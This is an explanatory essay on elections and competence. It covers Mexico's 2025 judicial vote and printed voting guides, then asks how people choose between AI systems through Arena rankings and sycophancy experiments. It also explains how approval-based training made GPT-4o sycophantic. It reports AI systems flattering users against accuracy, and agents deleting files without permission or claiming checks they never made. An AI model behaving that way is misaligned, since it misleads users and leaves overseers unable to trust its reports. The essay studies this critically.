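Voters often elect able officials when parties have already found able candidates. When voters face a long list of candidates they don't know, they tend to rely on simple cues, such as a printed list, a candidate's place on the ballot or a candidate's face. The largest recent case is Mexico's election of judges on 1 June 2025, which left the country with a far less experienced federal bench, although much of that experience was lost before anyone voted.

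### How Mexico elected its judges

From 1994, Mexico promoted federal judges through a career system based on merit. In September 2024, a constitutional reform proposed by President Andrés Manuel López Obrador ended that system and set out to replace every judge in the country by popular vote, about half of them in 2025 and the rest later. CIVICUS's *This is the largest experiment in justice systems ever undertaken by any*, an interview with the researcher Gladys Morales Ramírez, reports the government's argument that the courts lacked public legitimacy, suffered from corruption and nepotism, and failed to give ordinary people prompt justice.

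The executive, the legislature and the judiciary each set up a committee to screen applicants. Morena, the governing party, controlled the first two committees, according to *Mexico’s Judicial Elections and the Politics of Reform* (Judicature International, 2025), a discussion among three scholars of courts. Most members of the judiciary's committee resigned partway through, and the Senate, where Morena also had a majority, took over their work. *Elecciones judiciales 2025* (Fundación Konrad Adenauer México, 2026), a collection of critical studies, adds that the electoral court told the Senate to fill the judiciary committee's list by drawing lots among the applicants.

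The three committees never agreed on common criteria. IFIT (2026), an institute that advises on political transitions, describes the result as three parallel selection processes for the same posts. Together the committees received more than 33,000 applications and had only weeks to review them. Applicants needed a law degree and good marks, but no post required more than five years' experience, even on the Supreme Court, which had previously required ten.

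The ballot had 3,423 candidates for 881 federal posts: nine Supreme Court justices, five members of a new tribunal that disciplines judges, 17 electoral magistrates, 464 circuit magistrates and 386 district judges. Nineteen states elected local judges on the same day. Each voter received up to six federal ballot papers and filled in candidates' numbers by hand. The papers showed no party labels, and candidates could not accept donations or buy advertising. The National Electoral Institute (INE) put their biographies on a website, but Morales, who studies the judiciary for a living, needed two weeks to choose and left many of her votes blank.

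Turnout was about 13 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the presidential election a year earlier. Between 20 and 30 per cent of the votes were invalid, depending on the post. Opponents of the reform had called for a boycott. In surveys by the political scientists Amanda Driscoll and Michael Nelson, about 45 per cent of non-voters said they distrusted the process, and another 30 per cent said they did not know enough about how to vote or whom to choose.

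### The printed guides

Before the vote, people across Mexico received slips of paper listing the numbers to write on each ballot. Mexicans call these *acordeones*, their word for exam crib sheets. The legal scholar Julio Ríos-Figueroa told Judicature International that members of the governing coalition distributed them, and that appearing on one best predicted whether a candidate won, especially for the highest posts.

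The Centro de Investigación de Crímenes Atroces (CICA), a research centre that contributed to the Fundación Konrad Adenauer México volume, collected 69 cases of these guides across all 32 states. Most named no author, though some carried the logo of López Obrador's political movement. CICA then picked one guide at random from each state. In 20 states, the guide listed all nine of the eventual Supreme Court winners. Each winner appeared on at least 25 of the 32 guides, while more than half of the 64 candidates appeared on none.

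The ballot also showed which branch of government had nominated each candidate, which voters could use as a cue. A supporter of President Claudia Sheinbaum, López Obrador's successor, could look for the letters "PE", for *poder ejecutivo*. CICA's counts for the Supreme Court suggest this cue was not enough to decide the result.

| Who put the candidate on the ballot | Candidates | Winners |
|---|---|---|
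| Already a justice | 3 | 3 |
| Executive only | 19 | 4 |
| Executive and legislature | 6 | 2 |
| Executive and judiciary, or all three branches | 2 | 0 |
| Legislature only | 15 | 0 |
| Judiciary only | 14 | 0 |
| Legislature and judiciary | 5 | 0 |

The executive backed 27 candidates, and 21 lost. Voters who wanted the president's choices still had to know which of the 27 to pick, and the guides supplied that information.

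The guides may also have listed some people who would have won anyway. CICA claims that candidates who appeared on more guides received more votes, but the candidate with the most votes, Hugo Aguilar Ortiz, was on only 25 of the 32. Lenia Batres was on 31 and received about 400,000 fewer votes. Driscoll, whose preliminary research found that the guides had an outsized influence, says we may never know their true effect.

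In the race for the regional electoral court in Monterrey, the executive had backed nine of the 19 candidates, and all nine lost. CICA attributes their defeat to the opposition party that governs the state of Nuevo León. But one of the guides CICA found carried the name of the state's governor, Samuel García, so voters there may have been following a different list.

According to a dissenting opinion published by INE (2025), a majority of the electoral institute's governing council later ruled that the guides were a prohibited contribution of printed campaign material to several candidates.

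Condorcet's jury theorem gives no reason to expect voters to pick the more competent candidates when they copy the same list, because millions of their votes may contain no more information about the candidates than the list's author had. If the author chose candidates for their loyalty, the votes will favor loyal candidates.

### How the bench changed

Ríos-Figueroa and colleagues found that the newly elected federal judges had on average 14 years less experience than career judges, counting from the year each judge earned a law degree. Seven per cent of the elected judges had a doctorate, compared with 17 per cent of career judges, and 48 per cent had a master's degree, compared with 60 per cent. Forty-nine per cent of the elected judges had never worked in the federal judiciary, and 37 per cent had worked there only in junior posts such as clerk.

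México Evalúa's *Ante las elecciones judiciales de 2028, son necesarios mejores criterios para seleccionar* (2026), an article by a Mexican policy institute, counts judges' years of service in the judiciary. In August 2024, 1,597 federal judges, or 98 per cent, had at least ten years. By December 2025 the number had dropped to 1,109, or 71 per cent, and 331 judges had a year or less. These percentages cover the whole federal bench, including career judges whose posts were not yet up for election. If 98 per cent of those career judges still had at least ten years' service, only about half of the newly elected judges did.

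México Evalúa cautions that years of service are not the same as competence. A lawyer with 15 years in private practice may make a better judge than someone who spent 25 years rising through the courts. But a large group of people who have never run a hearing or drafted a judgment will probably make more mistakes at first.

There is still little evidence on how well the elected judges do their work. Rodríguez (2026), in *A un año de elección judicial, ministros y jueces no se han*, reported that José Ramón Cossío Díaz, a retired Supreme Court justice and critic of the reform, put the backlog of unresolved cases at about 60 per cent and said the figure came from the courts' own numbers. Without an equivalent figure from before the election, we can't tell whether elected judges are slower, and any court that replaces half its judges at once will fall behind for a while.

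Senator Javier Corral said Mexico's 2025 judicial election had removed nearly 60 per cent of the state judges trained to run a new system of civil and family justice (Sociedad Noticias, *Elección judicial de 2025 dejó fuera a casi 60% de juzgadores capacitados*, 2026). Losing them could delay the new system even if their replacements are capable.

An official evaluation in the state of San Luis Potosí was much more favorable. Quadratín San Luis Potosí's *Obtienen 98.48% de jueces evaluados en SLP calificaciones óptimas* (2026) reports that 55 of 66 judges were rated outstanding and ten satisfactory. Because all but one judge passed, the evaluation does little to separate good judges from bad ones.

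### How much of this did voters decide?

Even if voters had chosen the best candidate for every post, the federal bench would have lost much of its experience. The reform removed about half of the career judges in 2025. They could go on the ballot without facing a screening committee, but only a quarter of them ran. Driscoll says that many distinguished judges and lawyers declined to take part, and that pay cuts and political oversight have made the job less attractive.

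It is unclear how many of the career judges who ran won. Ríos-Figueroa says only 10 per cent did, which would be around 20 people. But in his breakdown of the elected bench, 14 per cent, or about 120 of roughly 850 judges, were neither newcomers to the federal judiciary nor former junior staff, and so had presumably been judges. If the second figure is right, more than half of the career judges who ran won, compared with about a quarter of all candidates, and voters would have favoured experience where they had the chance.

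A fair test of voters' judgement would compare winners with losers for the same post. The comparisons above are between the winners and the judges they replaced, so they combine the effects of the dismissals, the low entry requirements, the screening and the vote. CICA describes the 64 candidates for the Supreme Court as similarly qualified. If so, voters' choices among them could have made little difference to the court's competence.

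Mexico is also a poor guide to elections in general because of party control of the candidate lists and a ban on normal campaigning, which kept candidates from telling voters how they differed. Nelson contrasts this with the American states, where candidates can get on the ballot more easily and can campaign, and voters usually choose between a few names for each seat. The boycott may have tilted the result further, since turnout was higher in areas with more supporters of the president.

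The 2025 election may later provide a better test. Ríos-Figueroa says that officials chose at random which career judges would lose their posts first. Researchers could compare courts with newly elected judges to courts where career judges remain until the next vote, to see whose rulings higher courts overturn more often. That would measure the effect of the whole reform, not of the vote alone.

### Representation and corruption

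Supporters of the reform argued that the career system protected a closed elite, with many officials from the same families, and that judges earned high salaries and were remote from the public. They did not claim that the old judges lacked experience. Between 1994 and 2018, an average of 26 per cent of Mexicans told the Latinobarómetro survey that they had some or much trust in the judiciary. In 2017, 71 per cent of respondents to an official survey thought corruption among judges was very frequent.

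The election changed who sits on the courts. Its rules required balance between men and women, and Aguilar, who became president of the Supreme Court because he received the most votes, is the first Indigenous jurist elected to it. An exit poll by the newspaper *El Financiero* found that 54 per cent of voters backed candidates they saw as sympathetic to Morena, according to Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever judicial elections* (2025). Some voters may therefore have knowingly chosen judges who shared their values over more experienced candidates, which would be a gain in alignment but some loss of competence.

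The turnout is a problem for that defence, because people who distrusted the process mostly stayed away. Civil society groups also found that several candidates who passed the screening had credible links to drug traffickers or violent criminals, and some of these candidates won. Corruption was a real concern, but Ríos-Figueroa argues that the public blamed federal judges for the faults of police and prosecutors, whom the reform left alone. He says federal courts were considerably less corrupt than state courts.

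Public opinion of judges has improved slightly since the election. *Pese a elección judicial, 65% de quienes conocen trabajo de los jueces* (Maza, 2026) reports that 65.8 per cent of people familiar with judges' work considered them corrupt in early 2026, down from 69.0 per cent in 2025. The survey measures judges' reputation, which can change even if the number who take bribes stays the same.

### The rules for 2028

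Sheinbaum's government has since changed the procedure. Mexico News Daily's *Two years after landmark judicial overhaul, Sheinbaum proposes sweeping changes* describes her bill as in effect a recognition of various deficiencies in the 2025 vote. The reform took effect in June 2026 and moved the next judicial election from 2027 to 4 June 2028 so that it would not coincide with the midterm elections (Ruiz Rubio, 2026, *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028*).

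*Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2026) requires the three committees to use common criteria and tests of knowledge. Each committee will shortlist the four best-rated applicants for a post, then cut them to two by lot. In elections for circuit and district courts, voters will pick one person for each legal speciality from a short list of full names, instead of writing several numbers.

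Those changes should make the ballot easier to use without a guide. But nominations stay with the president, both chambers of Congress and the Supreme Court, whose current members were all elected in 2025. A party that controls all of these can still decide who appears on the ballot.

### Bolivia and the luck of the draw

Bolivia has elected its highest judges since 2011, under similar rules. The governing party had a large enough majority to choose the candidates alone, and candidates could not campaign. Instead, the electoral authority gave voters a guide to each candidate's education and career, and printed the candidates' photographs on the ballot. Driscoll and Nelson found that a candidate's position on the ballot was the strongest predictor of their vote share.

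Officials assigned those positions at random, so a good position could not have been a sign of ability. This makes the Bolivian result easier to interpret than the Mexican one, where the people who wrote the guides may have known something about the candidates they listed. Position was the strongest predictor but may not have decided most votes, since the other predictors may all have been weak. Many Bolivians refused to choose any candidate, and México Evalúa (2024) notes that most votes in these elections were blank or spoiled.

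Ballot order matters in American judicial elections too. Darren Grant's *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (2017) studied the 2014 party primaries and runoffs in Texas, where each county draws the order of names by lot. In contests for judgeships and other low-profile posts, moving from last place to first raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points. The effect was much smaller in a few prominent races. Voters could not use party labels to choose, because all the candidates in a primary belong to the same party.

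### Faces and floods

Voters who know little about the candidates may also judge them by appearance. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (2005), Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people photographs of the two main candidates in American congressional races and asked which one looked more competent. They discarded the answers of anyone who recognised a face. The candidate who looked more competent to most participants had won 72 per cent of the Senate races and 67 per cent of the House races. Judgments made after seeing the photographs for only a second were still useful for predicting the winner.

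The candidates' faces may not be why they won those elections. Stronger candidates may choose to run where they have a better chance, and may also have better photographs. *Looking the Part* (Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson, 2011) studied individual voters and found that appearance mattered most to those who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television. That pattern is hard to explain unless some people vote based on looks.

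A record in office gives voters better evidence of competence, but they may notice only part of it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American counties' votes for president with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief payments after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about 15 dollars of later damage.

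These voters responded to what the government had done, but they made the mistake of rewarding the part they could see. When flood damage is prevented, residents see nothing to thank anyone for, so a president who wants votes does better to wait for the damage and pay for repairs.

### Sweden's able politicians

Sweden offers the best evidence that elections can produce competent officials. Until recently, nearly all Swedish men took a cognitive test at about 18 for military service, and a psychologist interviewed many of them to assess their potential as leaders. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched these scores to the country's politicians. The men had received their scores long before any of them ran for office, so popularity could not have influenced the results.

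Politicians scored higher than the population on both measures. Elected councillors scored higher than unelected candidates, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, so family privilege cannot fully explain the result. Their parents' incomes and occupations were close to those of the general population, so Sweden got able politicians without giving up social representation.

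Swedish voters deserve only part of the credit, because they mainly choose between parties, and the parties decide who goes near the top of each list. Parties have a reason to look for talent because they compete with one another and will have to govern with the people they choose. In Mexico, one party controlled most of the nominations and had no such competition. The contrast suggests that the people who nominate candidates can matter at least as much as the voters, although the two countries differ in many other ways and Swedish councillors do a different job from judges.

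### Telling voters about performance

If ignorance is the problem, giving voters facts about performance should help. Researchers tested this in a coordinated set of field experiments called Metaketa I. *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), by Thad Dunning and colleagues, reports the combined results. Teams planned seven trials in six countries and completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. They agreed in advance how to analyse the results, so that nobody could later pick out the trials that had worked.

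Before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters information about politicians' performance, such as how well a local government delivered services or whether auditors had found misspent money. The teams had asked voters what they expected, so they could tell whether the information was good or bad news. On average, voters were no more likely to vote for the incumbent's side after good news, and no less likely after bad news.

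The Brazilian trial suggests one reason. In *Norms versus Action* (2019), Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo told voters in the state of Pernambuco whether official auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. Brazilians said they would heavily punish an imaginary mayor with rejected accounts, but those who learned that their own mayor's accounts had been rejected voted much as they would have done anyway. Most people already knew their mayor in other ways, and they weighed the rejected accounts against jobs, health care and old loyalties.

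Residents could be just as indifferent to the error rates a city publishes for its AI systems, especially if they have already used the systems and formed an opinion of them.

The null result applies to campaigns in which a neutral group hands out leaflets or shows videos shortly before a vote. But the Brazilian audits that Ferraz and Finan studied reduced the vote for corrupt mayors, especially where there was a radio station. Radio reaches a whole town at once and gives a mayor's opponents a story to repeat throughout the campaign, whereas someone who reads a leaflet at home may never hear it mentioned again.

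## What do people reward when they choose between AI systems?

People who choose between AI systems can try each one first, which Mexico's voters could not do with judges. They usually pick a much better system over a much worse one. But when systems are close in ability, people also reward long, neatly formatted answers, and those who want personal advice tend to prefer a system that takes their side.

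### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The largest record of these choices comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was for a time called LMArena. A visitor types in any question and gets answers from two unnamed systems. She votes for the answer she prefers, or marks the two as tied or both bad, and only then learns which systems wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the method when the site had collected about 240,000 votes. Arena (2026) reported a total of more than 82 million as of June 2026.

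Each vote compares two systems, but the site has to rank hundreds. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every system one score. If A's score is a and B's is b, the chance that A wins a vote is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two systems with equal scores each win half the votes. A lead of 0.5 means winning 62 per cent of votes, and a lead of 1 means winning 73 per cent. Arena finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so it can rank two systems that have never been compared directly if both have been compared with the same other systems. It publishes the scores on a larger scale, like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes.

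Visitors can recognise a large difference in quality. In the early data, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo won 90 per cent of its votes against Mistral 7B, a much smaller system. Chiang and colleagues also found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of experts.

The leading systems are now much closer together. In its everyday chat ranking on 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first of 427 systems with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 fifteenth with 1,493. On the standard Elo scale, the first would beat the fifteenth in only about 55 per cent of votes. If a city installed the winner for everyone, a small difference in votes would decide which system all its residents used.

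### Separating style from substance

Suppose system A leads system B by 0.2 on substance but trails by 0.3 on style because its answers are short and plain. Its total score is then 0.1 lower than B's, so it wins 47.5 per cent of votes and loses the election. On substance alone, it would win 55 per cent.

Arena's method for removing that effect, which it calls style control, appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran the site. It adds one term to the formula:

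P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s))

Here s is the advantage that A's answer gets from style. LMSYS measured four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A difference of 20 words therefore counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 words (20 ÷ 1,020, or 0.02), but for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words (20 ÷ 60, or 0.33). In a single calculation, LMSYS then estimated both the systems' scores and how much voters reward each feature.

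Length mattered far more than formatting. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS gave length a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. The correction also changed the ranking. The table shows some of the 2024 systems; those with the same rank were tied.

| System | Rank from votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
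| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini were small, cheap systems that had ranked level with much larger ones. Their fall in the rankings suggests that they had won many of their votes through presentation. The top system kept first place, so good style alone did not explain its popularity.

Style control can also overcorrect. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may be better because of the explanation, but the method could attribute part of that improvement to style. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials to address it. The four features also don't measure flattery. If two answers have the same length and layout, but one wrongly tells the user that she is right, style control does not remove the advantage that answer gains from flattery.

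Like Texas primary voters, who favoured names at the top of the ballot, Arena's voters are also influenced by position. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a bias towards the answer on the left in comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Voters in these comparisons also favoured systems from the company whose system had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them, which it can do because it knows where every answer appeared.

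### Do the votes track accuracy?

In July 2026 Arena published a check of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 of its comparisons. Software picked out claims that somebody could verify online, and AI search agents estimated the probability that each was true. In everyday chat, 87 per cent of the claims were true. Systems that won more votes tended to be more accurate, but the link was so weak that Arena called votes and accuracy "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated.

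As Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's systems and SpaceXAI's Grok systems rose in the ranking or stayed level. Anthropic's and Google's systems fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Answers about law and government, the category closest to housing benefit, were the least accurate.

Visitors who ask about something they don't know will often miss mistakes in the answer. Arena notes that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win their votes while introducing errors. But the weak relationship between votes and accuracy is only partly the voters' fault, since a system that says nothing useful makes no false claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) argues that most people would sensibly prefer a very informative answer that is 90 per cent true to a nearly empty one that is 100 per cent true. Arena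 therefore offers a combined ranking in which accuracy counts for 25 per cent, but visitors have to switch it on.

Voters' choices look better when compared with the results of an independent test from late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests systems on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The table compares its top three systems with Arena's ranking for everyday chat. The comparison is approximate because the two organisations ran Claude Opus 5.5 at different settings.

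| System | Arena rank, 22 November 2026 | Arena score | Net accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1,507 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 1,502 | 46 |

The three systems ranked in the same order for popularity as for reliability on this test. Three systems are too few to show that more reliable systems are generally more popular, and OpenAI's systems do not fit that pattern well. In Arena's July check, OpenAI's newest systems were generally more accurate than Anthropic's, yet no OpenAI system was in Arena's top 15 in November.

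The accuracy test also shows that which system is more competent can depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other system, but its net score of 46 implies that it got another 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong, because it usually declined to answer when it couldn't answer correctly. Fable is the better choice if mistakes are harmless, but Carbon is better once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A city deciding benefit claims would have to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the good of a right one before it could say which system was more competent.

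### Experiments with flattering systems

The systems on Arena differ in so many ways that users' votes cannot show how much people reward sycophancy. Researchers can better isolate the effect of sycophancy by giving one system different instructions and comparing how people respond.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two such experiments on personal disputes. In the first, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with a version of GPT-4o that either defended or criticised what they had done.

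In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher. They also trusted the sycophantic system 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. But the system also left them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. That willingness was 28 per cent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent lower in the real ones.

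These results may overstate how much people like flattery. In the second experiment, the alternative was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may simply have disliked being condemned. Each person also saw only one version, so never chose between them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then talked briefly with three GPT-4o systems, labelled only A, B and C, in random order. One agreed with and supported the user, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. Afterwards, people picked the system they most wanted to keep talking to.

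The sycophantic system won with 273 votes (54.6 per cent). Judging by the published test statistic, the other two got 125 and 102, so it would have comfortably beaten either one alone if its supporters had stayed with it. Neither the topic of the conversation nor the order in which people tried the systems made a clear difference.

People who chose the sycophant were especially likely to say it understood them best. Compared with people who chose the challenging system, they also found their choice easier to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging system more often said it gave the most objective advice.

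Feeling understood may be a real benefit to someone with a personal problem, so choosing the sycophantic system was not necessarily a mistake. But Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, assigning most of them to one of the three systems and the rest to none. Users of the sycophantic system kept finding it more helpful and understanding than users of the neutral one did. They ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). They did not become more open to being wrong or feel better understood by other people. These users have little reason to blame the chatbot and may vote for it again.

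### Accuracy, respect and the limits of flattery

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One kept its default behaviour, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, labelled "objective", was told to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

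All four versions did about equally well on ordinary general-knowledge questions, but they differed when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective version's final answer was then correct 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the default.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version each. The table shows how much higher people rated each of the other versions than the objective one, on a five-point scale.

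| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version was the least popular, and people also trusted it less than the default. Adding flattery to the default made it much less accurate without clearly improving any of these ratings.

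One possible reason is that the default was already very agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions, it sided with the user 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for a neutral system. People may also get tired of too much flattery, as the public backlash against a GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests.

The people who gave these ratings never saw the accuracy results, and the policy questions they discussed had no agreed right answer, so they did not knowingly choose falsehood over truth. The instructions also affected tone, so Naveed and Fain cannot say whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the system did it. If tone was the problem, a developer could fix it without losing accuracy.

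People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version, which was less popular, compared with 3.6 per cent of those with the default. A well-informed person may want to lose some confidence after hearing a good objection, but it is seldom pleasant. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The finished emails did not differ clearly in quality, so a flattering assistant may do little harm on an easy task.

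In the three-way choice that Ibrahim and colleagues set up, 45.4 per cent of people turned down the sycophantic system, so the preference for flattery was not universal. All the participants were choosing a system to talk to about their own lives. None of these experiments tested a choice made on behalf of others, such as a resident's vote on software that will decide other people's benefit claims. That resident may never receive compliments from the software, and could care more about its accuracy.

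### Users who can check the result

The pandering condition implies that pleasing answers should win fewer votes in coding, where users can soon check the result. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth for everyday chat on Arena but first in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) on the same date, 107 points ahead of the next system. The index covers more than a million sessions of real coding work by AI systems.

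Gemini 4 Carbon came first in Arena's (2026) chat votes overall, and it still came first when Arena counted only votes on questions about software. The order changed when systems had to do the software work themselves, so the difference is not simply that programmers have different tastes.

This fits the prediction but does not prove it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its rankings of working systems draw on both votes and what users do, such as downloading a file, complaining or asking the system to try again. Long coding jobs also require different abilities from chat, and Fable 5.2 may be better at them. A cleaner test would have the same people vote on two programs before and after running them.

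Work sessions can also expose faults that a chat voter would never see. In October 2026, Arena (2026) compared 27 systems across 90,000 sessions, looking for failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have made checks they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best at avoiding these failures, but of the three, only Opus 5.5 was in the top 15 for everyday chat the following month.

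Checking an AI system's work also takes skill. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. An experienced programmer might have noticed the problem and looked for help elsewhere.

### What people say they want

In surveys, people rank accuracy much higher. Naveed and Fain report that when Coelho and Hale asked people in several countries what they expected from AI, truthfulness came up more often than any other value.

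Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important different kinds of support would be when discussing a personal problem, either with an AI system or with somebody close to them. People thought understanding and reassurance were much less important from an AI system than from a friend or relative, but they valued practical information about equally from both. Yet when other participants tried three systems, being understood was one of the main reasons for choosing the most popular one.

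People could want the truth and still choose a sycophant if they mistake agreement for honesty or impartiality. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this. Each participant saw only one system, and those who saw the sycophantic one described it as "objective", "fair" or honest about as often as those who saw the critical one did.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because people who could compare three systems still preferred the sycophantic one. Many of them seem to have valued something other than objectivity in the conversation. Answering a survey about AI in general is also different from asking for help with a painful argument. Someone might reasonably want the truth about tax law and sympathy about a break-up.

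Some people may vote for a sycophantic AI system only because they mistake it for an honest adviser, and would reject it if they were well informed. A vote from someone who knows what the system does and still wants it is better evidence of alignment. Researchers could find out how common each case is by letting people choose, telling them which system had instructions to agree with them, and letting them choose again. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing whether this kind of disclosure changes people's preferences, but their own participants chose only once, without knowing which system had those instructions.

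## What happens to AI systems that are built to win approval?

AI systems trained on users' approval get better at winning it, and some also become more flattering or less truthful. But in one experiment, a system trained to win votes designed a rule for sharing money that made a group better off, and players preferred that rule after trying the alternative.

An AI system can learn to agree with users even if it doesn't want to be liked. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of answers that agree with a mistaken user, and to 60 per cent of answers that correct one. If the developer trains the system to produce more of whatever users rate highly, the system will agree with mistaken users more often. The developer can get a similar result by building several versions and releasing the most popular one.

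Developers have strong reasons to do both. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a December 2025 memo to staff that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

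Changing how much each training signal counts can reverse which answer a model learns to prefer. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' clicks score the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If clicks count for 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

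Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its specification discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to rely on the users' reactions instead.

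The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up at once and find out months later that it isn't, when nobody asks her to rate the answer again. In the pandering condition, q is close to zero in this case. However, users' feedback after the release was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem.

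OpenAI's account does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks, because the company had changed several things at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes another explanation, from OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, that the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had "unintended behavior effects".

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users in an A/B test liked it. This lets the company's own evaluators reject a model that users prefer, much as Maskin and Tirole recommend unelected evaluators for elected officials, but OpenAI's evaluators work for a company that gains from popularity.

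*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint, reported that a shift towards one-click feedback from users had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also greatly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump".

ziyunli's notes under the same title quote further passages from the Journal's article. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Pre-release versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

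If the Journal's sources are right, training on users' choices made GPT-4o much more popular but not much more competent. The sources gave no test scores, however, and people may have had good reasons to prefer a model that was no better at science. In his December memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". He thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach, according to Schechner and colleagues.

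### Testing many versions and publishing the best

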